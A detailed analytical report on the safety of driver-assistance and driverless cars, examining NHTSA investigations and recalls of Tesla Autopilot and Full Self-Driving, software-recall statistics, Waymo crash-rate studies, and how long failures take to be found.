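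By the time it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators examined onboard video, crash recorders and data logs in depth for 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. For the other 510, through August 2023, they relied mainly on the narratives Tesla had filed under the crash-reporting order, along with some videos and logs.

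They set aside 489 of the 956. In most of these, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully on, or the data were too thin to judge. The group also included 75 crashes involving Full Self-Driving Beta. The remaining 467 fell into three categories:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 crashes, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road, and usually left its lane almost immediately.
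- In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted off the road.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
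| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. NHTSA also examined what drivers did in 135 incidents. They braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

These figures alone don't show that Autopilot made people inattentive. Attentive drivers usually avoid hazards they can see for five seconds, so any collection of such crashes will consist mostly of inattentive drivers, with or without automation. The stronger evidence against the design is NHTSA's finding that these drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". They had passed the car's attention checks, so the criteria themselves were wrong, and enforcing them more reliably would not have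 helped.

The visibility times also show that a slow warning can come too late. If each of the 109 drivers had looked away when the hazard appeared, a five-second timer like Ford's would have given its first warning after the impact in 50 of the crashes. A 15-second timer would have done so in at least 90.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak attention checks with a system that was easy to turn on and did much of the driving. For example, if a driver nudged the wheel to correct the car's path, Autopilot resisted, and a firm enough nudge turned Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it after the correction. Tesla's design discouraged drivers from sharing the steering, and it helps explain the 111 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched Autosteer off by accident. Of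 the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it said suggests that the driver is not in control. The agency's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

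### A recall for insufficient controls

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings about NHTSA's tentative conclusions. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as Autosteer controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covers all 2,031,220 Teslas with Autosteer built up to that month, and the report estimates that 100% of them had the defect.

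The filing lists three mistakes a driver might make: being unprepared to intervene, failing to notice that Autosteer was off, and failing to notice conditions in which it worked less well. These closely match NHTSA's three crash categories. The filing doesn't identify any fault in the steering or braking. Describing the defect as a set of driver errors makes sense for a design that depends on the driver. Tesla relied on checks and warnings to keep the driver involved, and those failed.

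Tesla said in its filing that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and was issuing the recall to resolve the investigation. NHTSA nevertheless wrote in its closing summary that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion", which makes the filing sound like more of an admission than it was. The case for a defect rests on NHTSA's crash review.

The remedy was an over-the-air update that varied somewhat with the car's hardware. It made visual warnings more prominent and simplified turning Autosteer on and off. It added checks when the driver engaged Autosteer, when the car approached traffic controls, and when it was off controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

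Tesla said in its filing that it designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it operates with a separate feature for city streets. The remedy added checks on drivers who used Autosteer elsewhere but did not prevent them from using it there. Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways, which is a firmer control, but the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia both happened on highways, so the restriction didn't prevent them. On the day NHTSA closed the Autopilot case, it opened a recall query into whether Tesla's remedy was adequate.

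### When an attentive driver may be too late

In the Autopilot crashes, the driver usually had time to act. But Full Self-Driving also drives on city streets, where a sudden wrong turn may leave even an attentive driver too little time to react.

The February 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving Beta, number 23V-085, was for faults in the driving itself. Besides making the mistakes at intersections described earlier, the software sometimes didn't follow speed limits, according to *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology so much* (Bove, 2023). It also might "not adequately account for the driver's adjustment of the vehicle's speed" above the limit. Drivers of this Level 2 system were supposed to correct such mistakes, but Tesla still had to recall it, so a driver's duty to correct the software doesn't excuse the software's mistakes.

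NHTSA returned to these behaviours on October 7, 2025, when it opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.9 million vehicles, based on 58 incidents (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Fourteen were crashes, and 23 people were injured. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles, in some cases apparently after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there.

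In its document, NHTSA repeats that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, then asks whether some of the software's manoeuvres are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". A rough calculation shows how this could happen. A car approaching a red light at 40 mph and braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, starts to slow about 64 metres before the line. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, has to start reacting about 41 metres before it. That leaves the driver 1.3 seconds to realise that the car isn't going to stop. Drivers could brake earlier at every red light as a precaution, but then the software would no longer be handling those stops.

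Drivers could intervene more easily if the car showed its intentions in advance, but some owners complained that it gave no warning. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still open and that Tesla had received several extensions to its data deadline.

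If attentive drivers had no time to intervene, Tesla would have to make the software stop reliably at red lights or give drivers earlier notice of what it is about to do, because better attention monitoring wouldn't solve the problem.

### Warnings when the cameras fail

Full Self-Driving detects the road with cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began to phase out the radar it had used alongside them, and it introduced software called a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust have spoiled the camera images and warn the driver in time to take over. The design depends on this warning because a driver may see well through the windshield and not realise that the cameras no longer detect the car ahead.

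NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) defined the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to these conditions. NHTSA's 2026 document of the same title, which upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, defines it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The narrower definition suits a Level 2 system, whose designers may leave foggy roads to the driver only if the driver knows when the system can no longer handle them.

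The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. The log records such a warning even though it comes too late for the driver to act on. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with the same problems, and in each one the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

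Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The most recent step on record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2. It says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that intervening was their responsibility. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

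Tesla may have had a sensible reason for making the warning silent, since drivers who get too many loud warnings learn to ignore them. But a silent yellow message works best for a driver who is already looking at the screen, and may do little for one who isn't paying attention. If the detector recognised the fog and the driver missed the alert, the failure would lie in Tesla's choice of warning, but a chime would have made no difference if the detector never recognised the fog. NHTSA asked for the detector's error counts and the timing of its alerts, which should help show which of these happened.

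In the letter, NHTSA gave Tesla until August 12 to reply and asked whether it intended to file a recall for any of its changes. The agency was also examining six more incidents that might be related.

### Whose job is it to keep the driver watching?

Tesla says in its 2023 filing that the driver "is the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road. Ford likewise says that the driver is always responsible for operating the car safely, according to ArcaMax.

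This position is strongest for the Philadelphia crash, in which the driver was impaired, probably using a phone, and travelling about 27 mph over the limit. Such a driver could easily have had the same crash in a car with no automation. Drivers of Level 2 cars also have a legal duty to supervise, as NHTSA accepts in its documents.

The reply from human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, is that telling people to watch doesn't make them able to. Supervising a good driving system is a vigilance task, i.e. a long wait for something that hardly ever happens. If the software needs help once every 1,000 miles, a driver at 60 mph waits nearly 17 hours between interventions. Every uneventful hour also suggests to the driver that looking away is safe. (A person approving an AI agent's actions one after another has a similar job, which a later section discusses.)

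Better software can therefore make the car and driver together less safe. If the software needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to do so 1% of the time, there is one failure every 100,000 miles. An improved version needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but drivers have come to rely on it and now miss 20% of those moments. Failures then occur every 50,000 miles, twice as often. These numbers are invented, and if drivers missed fewer than 10% of those moments, the improved version would still reduce failures.

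Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, said in 2023 that drivers become comfortable enough to start "overtrusting the technology", as Bove reported. The NTSB similarly attributed both Ford drivers' distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. This explanation is plausible, but two crashes can't establish it, because many people also look at phones and navigation screens in ordinary cars.

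Whatever made the drivers inattentive, Ford was responsible for how it designed the car to behave when they were. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph over the posted limit and switch off automatic emergency braking while driving hands-free. If the car in Philadelphia had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact, and the rule against responding to stationary vehicles would not have applied.

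Advertising weakens the manufacturers' case further. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists fifteen public statements about Full Self-Driving and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, a user asks whether they can text while the car drives, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replies, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk shares a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. NHTSA also asks Tesla to list every form of misuse it considered when designing the system and every activity it considers acceptable while the system is driving.

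## What the records can and cannot show about frequency

A recall filing is good evidence that a failure can happen, and often of how it happens. A collection of filings also shows how varied the failures are, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they happen. Calculating a rate requires counts of both events and opportunities for them to occur, such as miles driven or school buses encountered. Companies largely decide which events lead to a recall, and they seldom report the number of opportunities in their filings.

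### Counting software recalls

Warren (2024), in *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution*, searched NHTSA's recall data from 1966 through 2023 for recalls that mentioned "software" in either the description of the problem or the corrective action. The first was in 1994, when BMW recalled cars whose double-locking feature could trap people inside. By the end of 2023 there had been more than 1,000 such recalls, potentially affecting 70.1 million vehicles.

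This rule includes recalls in which software was the repair as well as those in which it was the cause. Toyota's 2009 recall over trapped floor mats qualifies because Toyota updated its software to check whether the accelerator and brake were pressed together. Warren's later tracker also includes both kinds, using keyword searches and a manual review to find them, according to AutoSoftToday's *What is a Software Recall?* (2024). The tracker's 2026 list includes a Nissan recall for throttle gears that may break.

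The table below compares the tracker's counts, from AutoSoftToday's *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary*, with the official totals in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

| Year | All recalls | Software recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,093 | 110 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,050 | 120 | 11% |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 154 | 15% |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 186 | 17% |
| 2025 | 997 | 203 | 20% |

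The tracker added 80 more in the first five months of 2026. *Every vehicle software recall since 1994*, a page by the consultancy Envorso that uses the same data, gives a total of 1,612 as of November 24, 2026.

The share of recalls that involve software has doubled in four years. Cars contain more software than they used to, and manufacturers can also use it to work around mechanical problems, so the increase doesn't mean that car software has become twice as bad.

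The counts vary widely between sources. For 2023, the tracker lists 154 software recalls, but Warren's own follow-up article for WardsAuto (2024) gives 41. A law firm's analysis, reported by Dealership Guy (2024), found 82 recalls with software fixes that year. Its share was higher, at 23%, because it counted only 356 recalls in total. Even the tracker's own pages disagree on 2025, with figures ranging from 202 to 232.

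One of those pages, AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026), lists 240 recalls of all kinds by early April, of which 43 involved software. It also states that every recall in the quarter was software-related, but that is true only of the recalls in the tracker, which excludes those that didn't involve software.

### Few of these recalls are about driving decisions

Rear-view cameras that show no image are the most common specific problem. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* attributes 45 of its 232 recalls (19%) to them, and they accounted for 11 of 39 in the first quarter of 2026. Blank instrument panels and other display failures also led to recalls, but the published counts don't show that camera and display failures together form a majority.

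Cameras probably appear so often partly because a federal standard requires the image. A manufacturer has to recall a car that breaks a standard, even if no one can show that the car is unreasonably dangerous. No such standard covers driving decisions, so a recall over a driving decision depends on someone showing a defect. Recall counts therefore partly reflect which requirements regulators have written.

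Recalls of automated driving systems are a very small share of all recalls. NHTSA's chart of them lists only Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox for 2022 through 2025, and its scale stops at five recalls. Waymo and Zoox are the two listed for 2025, so they probably account for no more than about 1% of that year's 997 recalls. This category excludes driver-assistance recalls, such as Tesla's.

Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026), and Rivers reports two more that November. With so few cases, one or two filings can look like a trend. Eight recalls are enough to study how Waymo's software fails, but too few to estimate what proportion of its failures come from bad priorities.

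### Why some failures never reach the record

Manufacturers write the accounts and can leave out the cause, which is what an outsider most needs. The filings for the school-bus and flooding recalls, for example, describe the behaviour clearly but leave the cause field blank.

California's disengagement reports, which companies also write themselves, are a severe case of this problem. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, found distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023. An earlier study they describe covered a period with 159,840 disengagements. It discarded about 147,000 reports from two companies, largely because the companies gave every disengagement started by a human the same label, "operator takeover". Such a study's findings about causes therefore mostly describe the companies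 that gave more detail.

Redaction removes further detail from federal crash reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified those crashes in NHTSA's records but questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Without the narrative, a reader may know that automation was engaged and someone died, but not whether the car failed to brake or another driver hit it.

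A company that owns its fleet can also detect more failures than one that sells cars, because it can search its own logs while a carmaker may have to rely on owners' complaints. Complaints are a poor guide to recalls. For *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues searched about two million complaints to NHTSA and found 15,490 periods when complaints about a particular model and component were unusually frequent. Many of these periods never led to a recall, and many recalls came without such a rise in complaints.

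Suppose two companies each have 100 dangerous events in a year. One detects 90 of them in its logs, and the other learns of 5 from customers. If both report everything they know, the first will look 18 times as dangerous.

Companies may also differ in how readily they file recalls. Not every over-the-air update is a recall (Stanford CIS, 2024), and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update fixes a safety problem. If it calls a safety fix a routine improvement, the fix won't appear in the recall data unless NHTSA objects. Outsiders can't easily count these fixes, so nobody can say with much confidence which companies are the most forthcoming.

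Pressure from the regulator affects the counts too. Recalls that NHTSA classifies as "influenced" rose from 47 in 2024 to 123 in 2025. They were 12% of the 2025 recalls but covered half of the affected vehicles and equipment. Ford had already broken the annual record for recalls by the end of June 2025, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025's recalled vehicles, report finds*. That could mean Ford's cars were worse, that the company was searching harder for old defects, or both.

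### One recall is not one failure

The number of events behind a recall varies enormously, as does the number of vehicles it covers.

| Recall | Vehicles or driving systems | Known related events |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, rolling stops | 53,822 | None |
| Zoox, smoke | 105 | 1 |
| Waymo, utility pole | 672 | 1 |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | 13 |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 |
| Tesla, Autosteer controls | 2,031,220 | 467 crashes, by NHTSA's count |

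Zoox recalled its whole fleet (Ubergizmo, *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw*, 2026) after a single incident on June 20, 2026, in which a car apparently drove into a smoke-obscured fire scene (Barmann, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, 2026). A company that recalls its fleet after one event may be acting more responsibly than one that waits for 16, but each recall adds one to the count.

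Adding up the recalled vehicles doesn't help much, because the same vehicle can appear in several recalls. Waymo's first six recalls cover 13,057 driving systems in total, about three times the size of its fleet in November 2026.

Comparing companies fairly requires a rate, and the choice of denominator can reverse the ranking. The following figures are invented and cover two driverless-taxi companies over one year.

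| | Company A | Company B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 6 | 2 | A |
| Vehicles | 3,000 | 500 | |
| Miles driven | 60 million | 40 million | |
| Recalls per 1,000 vehicles | 2 | 4 | B |
| Recalls per million miles | 0.10 | 0.05 | A |
| Incidents behind the recalls | 12 | 40 | |
| Incidents per million miles | 0.2 | 1.0 | B |

Each of Company B's cars drives four times as far, so the company looks worse per vehicle but better per mile. The per-mile rate in the last row is the most useful for judging danger, because people outside the car face a risk from each mile it drives, regardless of how many filings the company makes. But calculating that rate requires a full count of incidents and a mileage figure, and a scraped gate still counts the same as an injured child.

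Waymo publishes its mileage, which allows a rough calculation of its recalls per mile. It filed two recalls a year in 2024 and 2025, then two in the first half of 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a total of 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, and Waymo gives 271.3 million through June 2026. That works out to one recall per 43 million miles in the earlier period and one per 50 million in the later one. Recalls came twice as often in 2026, but the calculated rate per mile did not rise because Waymo was also driving more. Six recalls are too few to establish that the rate was steady.

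### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo could reasonably object that recalls are the wrong measure. A driverless fleet might have many recalls and still crash much less than human drivers do, and there is strong evidence that Waymo's does.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is part of Waymo's own safety research and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares their rates with human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

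Waymo has since extended this work to all 271.3 million miles. It compares crashes regardless of fault and weights the human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The crash counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
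| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the Waymo counts alone, using an exact Poisson method, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not error in the human benchmark.

The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with the correction.

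An independent study found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Driverless companies report far smaller collisions than ordinary drivers do, so for the study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

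Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, to test whether Waymo only looked safer because the other cars were old. Compared with these recent cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

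The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Fatal crashes in the US happen about once in every 3.6 million hours of driving, as the engineer Steven Shladover notes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. At an average of 30 mph, that is one per 108 million miles, so human drivers would average only two or three over the distance Waymo has covered. Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes over that distance, that would be weak evidence about its fatal crash rate.

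These results also apply only to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes every company that files driverless crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types and can't be used to determine how often any of them happen. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

### What a good average leaves out

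A low crash rate is a strong reason to allow Waymo's cars on the road, but it does little to justify leaving a particular failure uncorrected, because the company can fix the failure and keep the crash rate low.

Some of the failures barely affect the average. Suppose a fleet illegally passes stopped school buses 10,000 times and hits and injures a child once. Only that collision would count as a crash, and it would be undetectable in the table above, where chance alone could have moved the count of 183 injury crashes up or down by more than 25. The injury would still be terrible, and the company could have prevented it if it already knew that its software ranked two rules in the wrong order.

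Waymo's benchmarks also exclude freeways, so they can't show whether its cars are safer than people around freeway construction zones.

Correcting one person who drives past a stop arm does nothing about other drivers, but a single software correction can reach every car in a fleet that runs the same faulty priority. Waymo was right to recall its software over the school buses even if human drivers pass stopped buses more often, because their behaviour doesn't make the software's mistake any harder to fix.

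The average crash rate should count for more when the proposed fix is to take cars off the road. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. Human drivers crashing at the benchmark rate would have had roughly 50 more injury crashes a month over the same distance. Parking the whole fleet over a rare failure could therefore easily do more harm than good. Keeping the cars away from the streets or situations where the failure occurs would preserve most of the benefit.

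## How long failures take to be found

A company cannot keep its cars out of a situation they mishandle until it knows about the problem. Until then, every car running the same software may repeat the mistake. The chronology in a Part 573 report lets readers work out how long the company took to find the problem, although the company decides which events to include.

### From release to public report

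The time between a software release and a public recall report breaks down into five intervals:

1. Release to first known event. The software is on the road, but nobody has a record of the failure yet.
2. First known event to recognition. A record exists, but nobody who can correct the software has identified the event as a failure.
3. Recognition to containment. The company knows about the failure, but the cars can still repeat it. Containment starts with the first measure that reduces the risk, such as a restriction on where the cars drive.
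4. Containment to full fix. This interval ends when every affected car has the final remedy.
5. Full fix to public filing. The company has finished the repair but hasn't reported it. Some companies file first, in which case this interval is negative.

The detection lag is the sum of the first two intervals. The table gives all five intervals for three Waymo recalls, based on the reports the company filed with NHTSA.

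| Interval | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to first known event | 33 days (Aug 20 to Sept 22, 2025) | Up to 1,495 days (Mar 17, 2022 to Apr 20, 2026) | Up to 1,486 days (Mar 17, 2022 to Apr 11, 2026) |
| First known event to recognition | At most 38 days (to Oct 30) | Same day | 9 days (to Apr 20) |
| Recognition to containment | 6 days (to Nov 5) | Same day | No exact date in April; same day in May (May 19) |
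| Containment to full fix | 12 days (to Nov 17) | Final fix still in development at filing | 41 days (May 19 to June 29) |
| Full fix to public filing | 23 days (to Dec 10) | Filed May 6, before the final fix | Filed June 17, 12 days before the fix was complete |

In the school bus case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Engineers had identified the behaviour sometime that month, so recognition took between 9 and 38 days. Waymo listed no restriction on the cars in the meantime. Some therefore kept driving with a known failure until the update reached the last car, 18 days after the decision.

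Waymo contained the flooding problem much faster because it didn't need to correct the software first. On the day of the event, it restricted where and when the cars could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall.

In the construction-zone recall, Waymo needed two attempts to identify the failure. On April 19, five cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and Waymo's committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Waymo had not recognised that cars could also enter a construction zone by driving between cones, as seven did in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. After those events, it restricted freeway driving until it could find the root causes. According to NHTSA's record, Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, four days before the last car received the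 update.

The legal deadline covers little of this time. On October 30, Waymo decided to fix the school-bus behaviour, but it didn't decide to recall the software until December 2. The five working days for filing a report run only from the decision to recall. The last row of the table may be off by a few days. NHTSA (2026) dates the flood report to May 1, although the copy on file has a submission date of May 6. A recall listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), similarly gives December 8 for the school-bus report.

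### Investigations that last for years

The two large Tesla investigations described earlier took far longer. The Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied began in January 2018. The agency opened its investigation in August 2021, and Tesla filed the recall in December 2023, 28 months later and nearly six years after the first crash. NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility in October 2024. In July 2026, 21 months later, the agency was still asking Tesla whether it intended to file a recall.

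These cases are hard to place in the table because it's unclear when the failures were recognized. Tesla knew about many of the crashes because it had reported them. The dispute was over whether the car or the driver had failed, and Tesla still disagreed with NHTSA's analysis when it filed the Autopilot recall. A company that owns a driverless fleet can't blame a driver, which removes one reason for delay.

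A company can know what its cars are doing without accepting that the behavior is wrong, even when there is no driver to blame. Tesla designed its cars to roll through stop signs in October 2020 and decided on a recall 15 months later, in January 2022. No monitoring system would have led to an earlier recall, because Tesla already knew what the software did.

Outside investigators also need time to establish causes. The NTSB opened its own investigation of the school-bus incidents in January 2026. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

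### New failures and dormant ones

The school-bus failure took 33 days to appear and the flooding failure took up to four years, but this doesn't mean Waymo watched for floods less carefully.

The August 2025 release changed how the cars behaved around school buses. Because the cars often encounter school buses, engineers could compare the rate of illegal passes before and after the release. They found the cause while analysing a rise in that rate.

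A dormant failure produces no such change. For years, the software may have been liable to drive into deep water, but nobody could see this until a car came to a flooded road. The March 2022 date appears in both the flood report and the construction-zone report, so it probably marks the earliest version of the driving system that the recalls cover, rather than a release that introduced either problem. The construction-zone failure also couldn't appear until the cars started driving on freeways. The four-year figures are therefore upper limits on how long the failures took to be found.

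A simple formula separates the two kinds of delay. Suppose a fleet meets a situation E times a week, mishandles a fraction f of those encounters, and the company notices a fraction d of the failures. The average wait for the first noticed failure is

1 / (E × f × d) weeks.

Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported. If E is 3,000, the cars fail once in 1,000 encounters and the company notices half the failures, the average wait is about five days. Now suppose the fleet meets deep water on a fast road twice a year, drives in every time, and the company always notices. The average wait is six months, although the software fails at every opportunity. (Apart from the "thousands", these figures are invented.)

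Better monitoring would shorten the first wait by raising d, but not the second, where d is already 1. To find the flooding failure sooner, engineers would have to create the situation themselves, in simulation or on a test track.

Waymo reported one flood event, but its cars may have driven into floodwater earlier without anyone noticing. A car that slowed down and got through would have suffered no damage, and the trip might have looked like a success. The school-bus failure was partly dormant too, since the wrong priority was already in the software before August but began to matter only with the new predictions.

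### Who noticed first

It's hard to say who first noticed the school-bus failure. Waymo says its field monitoring identified an event on September 22, 2025, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* reports that on the same day, a woman in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus.

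These could be the same event, but the descriptions differ. NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had stopped before going around the bus. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the car may have had a different problem from the one in the recall.

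Waymo also did not say when its monitoring identified the September 22 event, which the company only later determined was the first known case. Its engineers might have found the problem on their own, or the video and NHTSA's questions might have prompted them to look.

The video alerted NHTSA, which opened its investigation 25 days after the Atlanta incident, with that one media report and no crashes on file. The agency reasoned that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". This was a good inference. If bystanders film and publish one illegal pass in 20, a single video suggests about 20 illegal passes. In 2024, NHTSA had also opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 reports of unexpected driving and then found additional incidents, according to its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024).

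NHTSA learns of collisions much faster. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation within a week (NHTSA, 2026).

Police officers can notice problems that crash reports and bystanders' videos miss. By late 2025, Austin police were meeting Waymo every month. Lt. William White, who ran the meetings, told the local station KXAN that officers had seen the cars manoeuvre around them and disregard their directions when the light was green. Waymo replied that it had made progress in understanding gestures. It filed its recall over hand signals about a year later, after a collision. The recall involved an officer who was temporarily hidden from view, so the Austin officers may have seen a different failure. But disregarding an officer at a green light is similar enough to the recalled failure that the police reports look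 like an early warning.

Failures in driverless cars are hard to find partly because there is no driver to report them. When Tesla's 2021 update caused false braking, drivers felt the car brake and reported it within about a day. A passenger may feel nothing unusual when a driverless car illegally passes a school bus, and the children at risk are outside the car.

NHTSA could eventually establish how many of the incidents Waymo found itself. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how the company first learned of each incident and which internal process identified the ones it found on its own.

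### Austin's bus cameras

The most thorough outside evidence came from the Austin Independent School District, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras send footage of suspected violations to BusPatrol, a contractor whose staff filter out passes that don't appear to be offences. School police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains.

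Austin ISD's camera system recorded Waymo's violations from the first week of the school year in August, but nobody at the district had noticed a pattern, and its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. Officials searched their footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo's violations were easy to miss among those of other drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that drivers illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year in total. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, about 0.3% of that yearly total. Staff who judged each video separately would have seen an ordinary offence. The pattern became visible only when someone grouped the offences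 by owner and realised that the same software had been driving each time.

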